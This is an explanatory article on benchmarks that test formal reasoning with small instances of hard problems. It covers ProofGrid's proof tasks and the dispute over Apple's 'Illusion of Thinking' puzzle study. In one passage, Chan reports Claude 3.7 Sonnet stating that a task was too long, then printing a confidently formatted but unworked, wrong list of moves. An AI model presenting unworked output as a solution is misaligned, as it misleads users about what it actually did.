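# Easy-hard benchmarks: testing formal reasoning in language models with small instances of hard problems

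## What makes a problem easy-hard

An easy-hard benchmark tests formal reasoning in language models. Its problems come from families that become very hard as the problems grow, but each one is small enough to have a solution of manageable length. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses the term for part of ProofGrid, a suite of 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete formal proofs.

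A problem family is an infinite set of problems generated by one recipe and indexed by size. Each problem in the family is an instance. In the pigeonhole family, for example, the instance for a number $n$ is the claim that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with at most one pigeon per hole. The claim is false for every $n$, and it is easy to see why. Yet in some simple systems of logic, formal proofs that it is false get enormously longer as $n$ grows.

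### Formulas, clauses and refutations

Propositional logic combines variables that are either true or false into formulas, using "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\Rightarrow$). An assignment makes each variable true or false. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. For example, $a \land \neg b$ is satisfiable, because $a$ can be true and $b$ false, but $a \land \neg a$ is not. A formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ assignments, and a table listing its value under each one shows whether it is satisfiable. This table has 8 rows for three variables, but about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rows for 100 variables.

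Most programs that work on such formulas first convert them to conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause consists of variables or their negations joined by "or". Every propositional formula has an equivalent in CNF. For example, the conditional $a \Rightarrow c$ becomes the clause $\neg a \lor c$, since the conditional is false only when $a$ is true and $c$ is false.

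Premises entail a conclusion if every assignment that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. This holds exactly when the premises and the negated conclusion are unsatisfiable together, meaning that no assignment makes them all true. To prove a conclusion, it is enough to add its negation to the premises and derive a contradiction. A proof that a set of formulas is unsatisfiable is called a refutation.

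Resolution is the classic rule for producing refutations. It takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other containing that variable's negation, cancels the pair, and merges what is left into a new clause. Suppose that a meeting takes place on Monday or on Tuesday, that Ana attends if it is on Monday, and that she also attends if it is on Tuesday. Let $a$ stand for "the meeting is on Monday", $b$ for "the meeting is on Tuesday" and $c$ for "Ana attends". To prove $c$, add $\neg c$ and look for a contradiction:

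| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a \lor b$ | premise |
| 2 | $\neg a \lor c$ | premise |
| 3 | $\neg b \lor c$ | premise |
| 4 | $\neg c$ | negated conclusion |
| 5 | $b \lor c$ | lines 1 and 2, cancelling $a$ |
| 6 | $c$ | lines 3 and 5, cancelling $b$ |
| 7 | empty clause | lines 4 and 6, cancelling $c$ |

Strictly, line 6 should read $c \lor c$, which is the same as $c$. The empty clause on line 7 has no parts, so no assignment can make it true, and deriving it completes the refutation. Lines 1 to 4 were given in the problem, so the refutation takes three resolution steps. That number depends on the rule as well as on the problem. A system whose rule could combine three clauses at once might derive $c$ directly from lines 1, 2 and 3 and finish in two steps.

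Resolution is refutation-complete, which means it can derive the empty clause from any unsatisfiable set of clauses. But completeness gives no useful limit on how many steps the shortest derivation needs.

SAT solvers and theorem provers automate this work. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment satisfies a propositional formula. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the solver tries a value for one variable, moves on to the next, and backtracks when it hits a contradiction. Modern solvers also learn a new clause from each contradiction, which keeps them from repeating the same mistake. The four clauses about Ana need no guessing, because line 4 makes $c$ false, lines 2 and 3 then make $a$ and $b$ false, and line 1 fails. A theorem prover, such as Vampire, E, Prover9 or SPASS, searches for a formal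 proof like lines 5 to 7 above. These four provers also handle first-order logic, which adds "for every object" and "there is an object" to propositional logic.

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, and it is always small because it lists one value per variable. Refutations, which prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, tend to be exponentially bigger, according to *proof complexity and its relations to sat solving part 1*, a set of tutorial slides from a 2025 computer science conference. Anyone designing a benchmark that requires proofs has to account for this difference before testing a model.

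### Three meanings of "hard"

Computer scientists call a problem family hard on at least three different grounds.

One kind of hardness is NP-completeness. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. Cook and Levin independently proved that SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it (*12.2. The Satisfiability Problem*). A polynomial-time method for SAT would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. It was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's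 *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that neither people nor machines would settle it in his lifetime.

It is tempting to gloss "NP-complete" as "takes exponential time", but that was never the definition, and for one central problem it is now false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has three parts, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of its algorithm, for a formula with $m$ clauses, as

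$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. 3-SAT is still NP-complete, and the new bound is still far above any polynomial.

Undecidability is a stronger property. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however slow, halts with the right answer on every instance. Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937 proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops, is also undecidable.

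The third ground is the length of the proofs themselves. A family has no short proofs in a given proof system if the length of the shortest proof outgrows every polynomial in the size of the instance. Even a prover that never took a wrong turn would have to write out the whole proof. Researchers have shown, without assuming anything about P and NP, that several families, including pigeonhole formulas, have no short proofs in resolution. But such a result holds only for the system in question, and the same formulas may have short proofs in a richer one. *Proof Complexity Notes*, a set of university course notes, shows that a system with short proofs of every propositional truth exists if and only if NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Whether NP equals coNP is also an open question.

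### Families and instances

None of these labels applies to a single small problem. In complexity theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, it is infinite sets of objects that have a complexity. The standard measure for an algorithm $M$ is its worst case at each size,

$$t_M(n) = \max\{\,\mathit{time}_M(x) : |x| = n\,\},$$

where $x$ ranges over the instances of size $n$. Theorists then compare these functions only by how they grow once $n$ is large. The maximum hides every easy instance that shares its size with a hard one, and the comparison at large $n$ leaves out whatever happens at small $n$.

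The encyclopedia article compares algorithms with running times of $2^{0.000001n}$ and $n^2$. The usual standard classifies the first as infeasible and the second as feasible, but at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ the first takes 2 steps and the second takes a trillion.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates the same gap in the opposite direction. Using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer has enough memory for an input of that size. The result overturned a central belief about how the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows, but it doesn't speed up the solution of any formula that a computer could store.

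A single instance of an undecidable problem has the answer "yes" or "no", so one of two trivial programs prints the right answer, and a lookup table can answer any finite list of instances. We may not know which program or table is correct, but one exists, so a benchmark of a few hundred problems cannot itself be undecidable or NP-complete. Similarly, a family of formulas that requires long proofs in general can include instances with short ones. The smallest pigeonhole instance puts two pigeons into one hole and has three clauses: $p_1$, $p_2$ and $\neg p_1 \lor \neg p_2$. Two resolution steps refute it.

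The difficulty of an instance depends on more than its size. Hazra and colleagues use random 3-SAT formulas, which solvers handle quickly when the ratio of clauses to variables is well below or well above 4.27, but much more slowly when it is near that value. Many SAT instances of practical interest are also easy for solvers, and according to Computational Complexity, this could remain true even if P and NP are different.

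### What ProofGrid means by the term

Arkoudas and Batzoglou base their definition on this gap. They call their problems hard because the general families are challenging, and easy because ProofGrid uses only "instances whose size and difficulty are strictly bounded". The benchmark measures size mainly by the number of clauses, which is usually no more than 100, and difficulty by the length of a resolution proof, which is always under 300 steps.

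An easy-hard problem needs limits on both the number of clauses and the length of the proof. A pigeonhole formula with eleven pigeons and ten holes has 561 clauses. As the number of holes $n$ increases, the number of clauses grows only about as fast as $n^3$, but the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially, so a cap on clauses does not guarantee a short proof. A cap on proof length does not guarantee a short problem statement either, because a problem with a three-step proof can include thousands of premises that the proof does not need, called distractors.

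Most of ProofGrid's problems of this type begin as an unsatisfiable set of formulas $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The benchmark then typically presents $p_2, \dots, p_n$ as premises and requires a proof of $\neg p_1$. This reverses the step used in the example about Ana. Removing $\neg c$ from the four contradictory clauses leaves three premises from which to prove $c$.

In "easy-hard", "easy" means that a proof of moderate length exists and that a theorem prover has found one. The problem may still be difficult for a language model or a person working by hand. "Hard" is used more loosely than in any of the three technical senses. For example, some of ProofGrid's problems are long chains of if-then rules, which fast algorithms can solve at any size.

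Other benchmarks apply the same idea without the name, but they differ in what they bound, how solutions were checked to exist, and what a score is taken to show. The bound may be on the number of variables, the number of clauses, the length of a known proof or the length of the answer, and limiting one of these need not limit the others. A SAT solver's verdict establishes that a conclusion follows but doesn't by itself show whether a short proof exists. A proof from a theorem prover settles both. The meaning of a score depends heavily on what the model had to produce, since guessing gets about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a valid proof. Even a high score for valid proofs covers only instances of the sizes tested, and the model might still have no method that works on larger ones.

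Checking that a problem is solvable matters because an impossible task cannot distinguish a strong reasoner from a weak one. If the conclusion does not follow from the premises, every attempted proof fails, and a grader who expects a proof will mark down a model for correctly answering that no proof exists.

Enormous tasks make poor tests for a different reason. Language models write their answers in small units called tokens and can produce only a limited number of them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that failure is "not very diagnostic" when the answer is very long, because a flaw in the reasoning is hard to distinguish from running out of tokens or a truncated answer. They add that the solutions to such puzzles often repeat one fixed pattern, so the test is mostly of bookkeeping. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model knows the right method and gets each step right with probability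 0.999, independently of the others. It completes 100 steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks, which is more than a million for 20 disks. At that size, one would expect a score of zero whether or not the model understands the puzzle.

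## Puzzles with no cap on solution length in The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, reports the best-known test of language models on the Tower of Hanoi. The test enlarged four puzzles, each of which can grow to any size, until the models failed. It set no limit on solution length, and some of the puzzles, as the paper describes them, have no solution. Several published critiques followed, and the dispute was largely over whether the failures came from poor reasoning or from the choice of test items.

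### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks. People scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models scored lower, possibly because their training data included the older problems. Puzzles also let an experimenter change the size of a problem without changing its rules.

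| Puzzle | Task | What $n$ counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | disks | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | checkers of each colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | actor–agent pairs | grows roughly in line with $n$ |
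| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order | blocks | grows roughly in line with $n$ |

A model had to print a complete list of moves that solved the puzzle, but the solution did not have to be the shortest. A simulator carried out the moves one by one, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

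Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared "thinking" models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with similar models that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. The scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed to zero, at a puzzle size that depended on the model.

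Two further results made the study famous. The thinking models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, even though most of their token budget was left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models scale their reasoning. When they put the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size.

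### How long a Hanoi answer gets

To move $n$ disks, one first moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, then the largest disk, then the other $n-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves $T(n)$ is therefore $2T(n-1) + 1$. Since one disk takes one move, $T(n) = 2^n - 1$, so each extra disk roughly doubles the solution's length.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a move takes about 10 tokens to write in the required format. At that rate the answers compare with the 64,000-token budget as follows:

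| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The full list fits for at most 12 disks, and only if the model writes it just once. With 13 or more disks, a score of zero was certain. The prompt also told models to include the full list whenever they explored a solution in their thinking, and a model that wrote it once there and once in the answer would run out of room at 12 disks.

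But the models failed well before that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode was nearly perfect on five disks and close to zero from eight. The list of moves for eight disks takes up 4 per cent of the token budget. Lawsen's note, most of it written by the model Claude Opus, originally put the ceiling at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. That figure assumed that models repeat the whole list at every step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the figure to 12 or 13 and conceded that the collapse comes earlier. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the note had been a joke full of errors. The corrected arithmetic is still sound, and it rules out the token limit as the cause of failures at eight, nine and ten disks.

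Another explanation is that models cut long answers short. Lawsen quotes a model writing that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Chan (2025) reran the Hanoi task in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* and saw similar behaviour. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working it out. This would explain the drop in token use without assuming a limit on reasoning. It explains the results at eight disks less well, because Chan saw the behaviour only from nine disks up.

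Even a small error rate per move also makes long solutions likely to fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake on ten disks at around move 100, about where we would expect it from a model that gets 1 per cent of its moves wrong at random. Such a model would solve five disks 73 per cent of the time, eight disks 8 per cent of the time, and ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. Claude fits this pattern only roughly, since it did better on five disks and tended to make its first mistake on eight disks at around move 50.

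With 12 disks, models sometimes made a mistake before move 50, though they had made more than 100 correct moves with ten. Shojaee and colleagues argue that a model applying one consistent method should not behave like this, and they take it as evidence of something worse than occasional slips. But a slip rate of 1 per cent per move would produce the same pattern, because 40 per cent of attempts would contain a mistake in the first 50 moves and 37 per cent would get through the first 100 without one.

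In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effect of answer length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the success rate still fell as disks were added, and from about eight disks the model failed consistently. This is good evidence that output length is not the whole explanation. Errors could still accumulate, however, because a run succeeded only if every batch of moves was right. Restarting from the middle of a solution may also be harder than continuing a pattern already in the output.

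Their other experiment is more favourable to Apple's reading. Two copies of the model took turns, and they struggled with as few as four disks. In most trials they broke no rules but moved disks back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to the goal, which neither a token limit nor an occasional illegal move can explain.

### River Crossing instances with no solution

Every Tower of Hanoi has a solution. River Crossing is different, because whether everyone can get across depends on the boat. With $N$ pairs and a boat that holds $k$ people, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the condition from earlier mathematical work: a solution exists exactly when

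$$k \geq 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \leq 2k - 1.$$

A boat for two can therefore get up to three pairs across, and a boat for three can get up to five across. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for two with two or three pairs and, according to their main text, a boat for three with any larger number. Their instances had solutions for two to five pairs but not for six or more.

The simulator gave credit only for a list of moves that brought everyone across, so a correct reply of "there is no solution" would have scored zero. Lawsen argues that models lost marks for recognising the impossibility, but the note does not include an answer in which a model did so.

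It is unclear whether the Apple team used a larger boat for larger puzzles. A reader of Chan's post noticed that the paper's appendix mentions a boat for three only for puzzles of up to five pairs. Chan agreed that the appendix more naturally implies a larger boat beyond that size, but noted that the main text gives the capacity as three and that the paper never gives another.

The impossible instances probably changed the overall result very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings, and made its first mistake as early as the fourth crossing. Accuracy had already reached zero before the puzzles became impossible at six pairs. Still, the zeros from six pairs on gave no evidence about the models, and they made the failure look more extensive than the experiment could establish.

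When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable instances only, it did well even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy for any number of pairs, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same exchange can repeat until everyone is over. That takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but none of them needs any thought once the pattern is clear. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues partly attribute the peak at five pairs to larger groups having more solutions with the same boat, but by their own rule larger groups can't cross in that boat at all.

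Some of the improvement must come from the model rather than from better test items, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the small puzzles for a two-person boat, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed on a solvable instance.

### Answering with a program

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer, asking the models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 all reached what Lawsen calls "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas a list of the moves would need about 328,000. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for a firm statistical result.

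This result can be interpreted differently depending on what one thinks the test was for. Shojaee and colleagues argue that carrying out a given algorithm should take much less computation than inventing one, so a model that fails even with the algorithm in its prompt has a serious weakness. Chan replies that the models could already produce the algorithm, and the hard part is carrying it out by hand for hundreds of steps. Chan admits to being almost certain to make a mistake when writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and would write a script instead. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) praise the rigour of the experiments but attribute the "reasoning cliff" to their setup, and propose calling it an "agentic gap".

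The two sides agree on most of the facts. Models of early 2025 could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry it out in text. Neither result is much evidence of whether a model can find a method for an unfamiliar problem, because the Hanoi algorithm is in many textbooks and a model may be reproducing it.

The two puzzles also differ in how much searching they require. Lawsen and Chan point out that a simple rule fixes each next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires a search, so it is unsurprising that a model could manage 31 moves of one and not 11 of the other. In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that such comparisons concern large sizes and do not apply to small ones. Counting positions gives them some support, since six people and a boat can be arranged on two riverbanks in at most 128 ways, while eight disks can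 be arranged on three pegs in 6,561. But a model that follows the Hanoi rule never has to search those positions, so the reply doesn't answer the objection.

The Illusion of Thinking suggests that models do poorly on River Crossing because puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web. Chan found plenty of three-pair solutions under the traditional names "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands", and reports that models do much better when the prompt uses one of those names. If so, the puzzle partly measures whether a model connects it with a solution from its training data.

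The wider claim about reasoning looked weaker in the months that followed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that reasoning models soon won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are hard to solve but have proofs that fit on a few pages, almost the reverse of a 15-disk Hanoi. The same article cites Santa Fe Institute work in which models did well on visual puzzles by using shallow shortcuts, so high scores on short problems need scrutiny too.

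### The version published at NeurIPS

Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper before it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025. They removed the Hanoi instances with more than 12 disks, which eliminated the answers too long for the budget. They also limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, which eliminated the puzzles that had no solution.

They also changed the Blocks World prompt to ask for a sequence of moves instead of the "minimum" sequence. The simulator already accepted any valid sequence, and Lawsen had objected that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in general and that a model might waste effort on a requirement nobody checked. A new filter keeps only answers in the requested format, which should exclude those that stop partway and describe the rest. It would not exclude the kind of answer Chan saw, a correctly formatted but wrong list that the model had never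 worked out.

Another addition addresses random sampling. A language model normally picks each token partly by chance, so critics could blame a long answer's failure on an unlucky pick. The Apple team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes this randomness. The model then failed completely at eight disks, whereas with normal sampling it had solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and failed completely at nine. Chance picks were therefore not the main cause. However, a model without randomness can still get one step in a hundred wrong, so the experiment does not rule out a build-up of errors.

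In the appendix, Shojaee and colleagues also defend their decision not to let models use tools such as a code interpreter. In the main text, they now write that accuracy falls to "near-zero" instead of "zero", but they still report the three regimes, the collapse and the drop in token use. The collapse at eight or nine disks remains after the faulty items are removed, and its cause is still disputed.

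### Long tasks made of easy steps

Solution length is a nuisance when a benchmark is meant to measure something else, but Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied it directly in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They generated tasks whose steps stay easy as the number of steps grows: counting words or letters, evaluating and negating logical formulas, solving arithmetic word problems, and planning trips between cities. They describe the tasks as becoming more tedious but not more difficult.

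In one task, a model reads a paragraph and counts how often each of several words occurs. The score is the share of instances that the model solved in at least one of five attempts. For six words, raising the minimum paragraph length from 50 to 150 lowered GPT-4o's score from 75 to 30 per cent, DeepSeek-R1's from 95 to 35, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking from 80 to 40. OpenAI's o1 fell only from 100 to 95.

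The answer is always six numbers, however long the paragraph, so no model failed because its answer would not fit. Every paragraph also has a correct count. The design therefore avoids both clear faults in the first version of the Apple study, and the scores still fall. Malek and colleagues call the Apple experiment "somewhat flawed" but report the same general trend in their own results.

They attribute the failures to several causes. Small errors accumulate over many steps, models overlook relevant details in long texts, and on logic questions they sometimes guess or take shortcuts that work only for small formulas. This conclusion is more modest than a fundamental limit on reasoning, and the experiments support it better, since miscounting words in a long paragraph shows only that a model is unreliable at long tasks.

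Malek and colleagues also found failures unrelated to length. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each became trivial. In one original, there are 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and the answer is no. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models did well on the originals but poorly on the trivial versions, where they often repeated the reasoning that the original needed. They did better when the same easy problem came in a new setting, such as football fans changing teams.

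### What a cap and a solvability check would each catch

A cap on solution length would have excluded every Hanoi instance whose solution could not fit in the token budget. It would also have limited how many errors could accumulate and given models less reason to abbreviate. The cap has to be fairly tight because each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. ProofGrid allows fewer than 300 resolution steps per problem. The same limit on Hanoi moves would admit eight disks (255 moves) and exclude nine (511 moves), though a disk move is not equivalent to a resolution step.

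Requiring each puzzle to have a known solution below a fixed length would exclude both the impossible River Crossing instances and the Tower of Hanoi instances whose solutions are too long. A cap on puzzle size would not have excluded the River Crossing instances, because six pairs and a boat is a small puzzle. A solvability check would have excluded them, and a program could run it quickly, because twelve people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in at most 8,192 ways. But the same check would have accepted the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, or with 50, since those puzzles have solutions.

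Neither precaution deals with memorised answers. Both versions of the chameleon puzzle are short and solvable, but a model can still get the easy version wrong by reciting the answer to the hard one.

A benchmark with a low cap also cannot locate the point where a model breaks down if the model solves everything below the cap. Shojaee and colleagues increased puzzle size until accuracy reached zero, so they could see where each model broke down and compare those sizes across models. On the word-counting task of Malek and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 scored 95 per cent or more at every setting in the main results, but it fell below 40 per cent when they raised the minimum paragraph length to 2,000 and asked for three or more words.

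## How ProofGrid kept 300 propositional problems small

ProofGrid limits the length of solutions, unlike the first version of the Apple study. Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced the benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (2025) and tested 15 models on it. Their extended 2026 paper covers 24. The easy-hard problems are in a division called PL3, which has two tasks. In PL3-PW a model writes proofs for 300 propositional problems, and in PL3-PC it checks 300 finished proofs of largely the same problems.

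### Aims and design rules

Most reasoning benchmarks check only a model's final answer, so a model can get full marks with faulty reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou wanted to score the reasoning itself, so they asked for proofs in a formal language that a program can check. Because the problems use bare symbols such as $A_1$ and $A_2$, a model has no facts about the world to recall.

ProofGrid has five design rules. Tasks should separate strong models from weak ones, except for a few "frontier" tasks meant to be too hard for almost all models. Solutions should not depend on mathematical knowledge. The tasks should not be easy to solve with code. Inputs and outputs should not be excessively long. Difficulty should not come from tricks, obscure rules or the quirks of particular models.

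PL3 easily satisfies the rule about length. Excluding one family with much longer proofs, the instructions and proof in PL3-PC together average 6,900 tokens. GPT-5 could write up to 72,000 tokens per answer, so a proof of that size would use less than a tenth of that limit.

The rule about code fits PL3 less well. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that no standard algorithm writes proofs in a nontrivial proof system, and that a model could not build one mid-task. But they also call ProofGrid's problems "trivial by the standards of mature methods", and they used a program to translate proofs from the theorem prover Vampire into PL3's language. A model with access to Vampire could presumably do the same. Models couldn't run code in the test because each had to answer in a single call without tools.

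### From clauses to a proof problem

Most PL3-PW problems began as an unsatisfiable set of clauses from one of eight families, which include pigeonhole, graph-colouring and parity problems. Item 233 comes from the easiest family, in which a chain of rules leads from a starting fact to a target. To make it, a program built a random network of eight nodes, layer by layer, and added some extra links. Every node except node 1 depends on earlier ones. The program then passed the network to cnfgen, a library that generates formulas from known problem families. The nine resulting clauses state that node 1 holds, that each later node holds if the nodes it depends on hold, and that node 8 does not hold, so they contradict each other.

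Over 95 per cent of the 300 problems have at most 100 clauses, so up to 14 could exceed that limit.

The next step turns the clauses into ordinary formulas, often conditionals. For example, the clause $\neg A_1 \lor A_2$ can become $A_1 \Rightarrow A_2$ or the equivalent $\neg A_2 \Rightarrow \neg A_1$. Item 233 uses the second form. This rewriting does not change what follows from the premises, but it makes the chain of rules harder to see.

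One formula then leaves the set and its negation becomes the goal. In item 233 that formula is $\neg A_8$, so the goal is $A_8$ and the other eight formulas are the premises:

| Premise | As the model sees it | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | $A_1$ | $A_1$ |
| $P_2$ | $\neg A_2 \Rightarrow \neg A_1$ | $A_1 \Rightarrow A_2$ |
| $P_3$ | $A_2 \Rightarrow A_3$ | $A_2 \Rightarrow A_3$ |
| $P_4$ | $\neg A_4 \Rightarrow \neg A_3$ | $A_3 \Rightarrow A_4$ |
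| $P_5$ | $\neg A_5 \Rightarrow \neg A_4$ | $A_4 \Rightarrow A_5$ |
| $P_6$ | $\neg A_6 \Rightarrow \neg A_2 \lor \neg A_5$ | $A_2 \land A_5 \Rightarrow A_6$ |
| $P_7$ | $A_6 \land \neg A_7 \Rightarrow \neg A_3 \lor \neg A_2$ | $A_2 \land A_3 \land A_6 \Rightarrow A_7$ |
| $P_8$ | $A_3 \land A_6 \land \neg A_8 \land A_7 \land A_4 \land A_2 \Rightarrow \neg A_1$ | $A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3 \land A_4 \land A_6 \land A_7 \Rightarrow A_8$ |

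In a small minority of problems, all the formulas stay as premises and the goal is *false*, a symbol for a contradiction.

Finally, Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran theorem provers on each problem and required at least one resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps. Most problems have a proof of fewer than 150 steps. The conference version required a proof of fewer than 150 steps for every goal, not counting the steps that converted formulas to CNF. The extended paper keeps that limit when selecting graph-colouring problems, which come from random graphs.

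### Distractors and hidden contradictions

A set of formulas can be unsatisfiable because of only a few of its members. An unsatisfiable core is a subset that is contradictory but stops being so if any member is removed. Formulas outside the core are distractors. They are not labeled as such, so a model has more premises to search through.

Item 144, a graph-colouring problem, shows how this happens. Its premises describe a graph in which each node must take one of three colours and linked nodes must have different colours. Four of the nodes are all linked to one another, so three colours are not enough. In clause form, the contradiction needs four clauses that require each of these nodes to have a colour, and 18 that prevent linked nodes from sharing one (six links times three colours). Any premises about other nodes are distractors.

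If the formula that became the goal was outside a core, the remaining premises contradict each other and therefore entail everything, including both the goal and its negation. This happens in item 144, where Gemini 3.1 identified the four nodes and planned to derive *false* from the premises without using the goal.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that these contradictions are deeply hidden, and that finding one means reconstructing the structure behind the formulas. That seems a fair defence, because the model still has to do the difficult part. But two problems from one family can require different strategies. In one, the model has to work towards the goal, while in the other it can ignore the goal and look for a contradiction.

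ProofGrid's simpler PL1 division excludes both complications by using a SAT solver to check that every premise is necessary and that the premises are consistent. Item 233 happens to meet both conditions. Its goal no longer follows if any premise is removed, and its premises are all true when every variable is true.

### NDL0 and the five-formula rule

Models write their PL3 proofs in NDL0, a reduced version of a language called NDL that other ProofGrid tasks use. NDL has 24 basic inference rules, each with its own name and conditions. NDL0 replaces them all with one kind of step:

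$$p \ \textbf{from}\ p_1, \dots, p_n \qquad (n \leq 5).$$

The step asserts that $p$ follows from the cited formulas $p_1, \dots, p_n$. A checker first confirms that there are at most five cited formulas and that each is a premise, a current assumption or an earlier result still in scope. It then uses a SAT solver to test whether $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and $\neg p$ are unsatisfiable together. If they are, the checker accepts the step and $p$ becomes available to later steps.

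The proof about Ana's meeting took three resolution steps, but it takes only one in NDL0: $c$ **from** $a \lor b$, $\neg a \lor c$, $\neg b \lor c$.

A proof can also make a temporary assumption. If a model assumes $p$ and derives $q$, it may conclude $p \Rightarrow q$. To prove $p$ by contradiction, the model assumes $\neg p$, derives *false*, and concludes $p$ from $\neg p \Rightarrow \mathit{false}$. Apart from assumptions, an NDL0 proof is a sequence of **from** steps. The language is sound because the solver checks every inference, and complete because **from** steps can replace all 24 NDL rules.

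NDL0 can also reproduce a resolution proof step by step, since each resolution step combines two clauses and a **from** step may cite five formulas. So if a problem has a resolution proof below the length limit, it also has a proof of similar length in NDL0, the language the model has to use.

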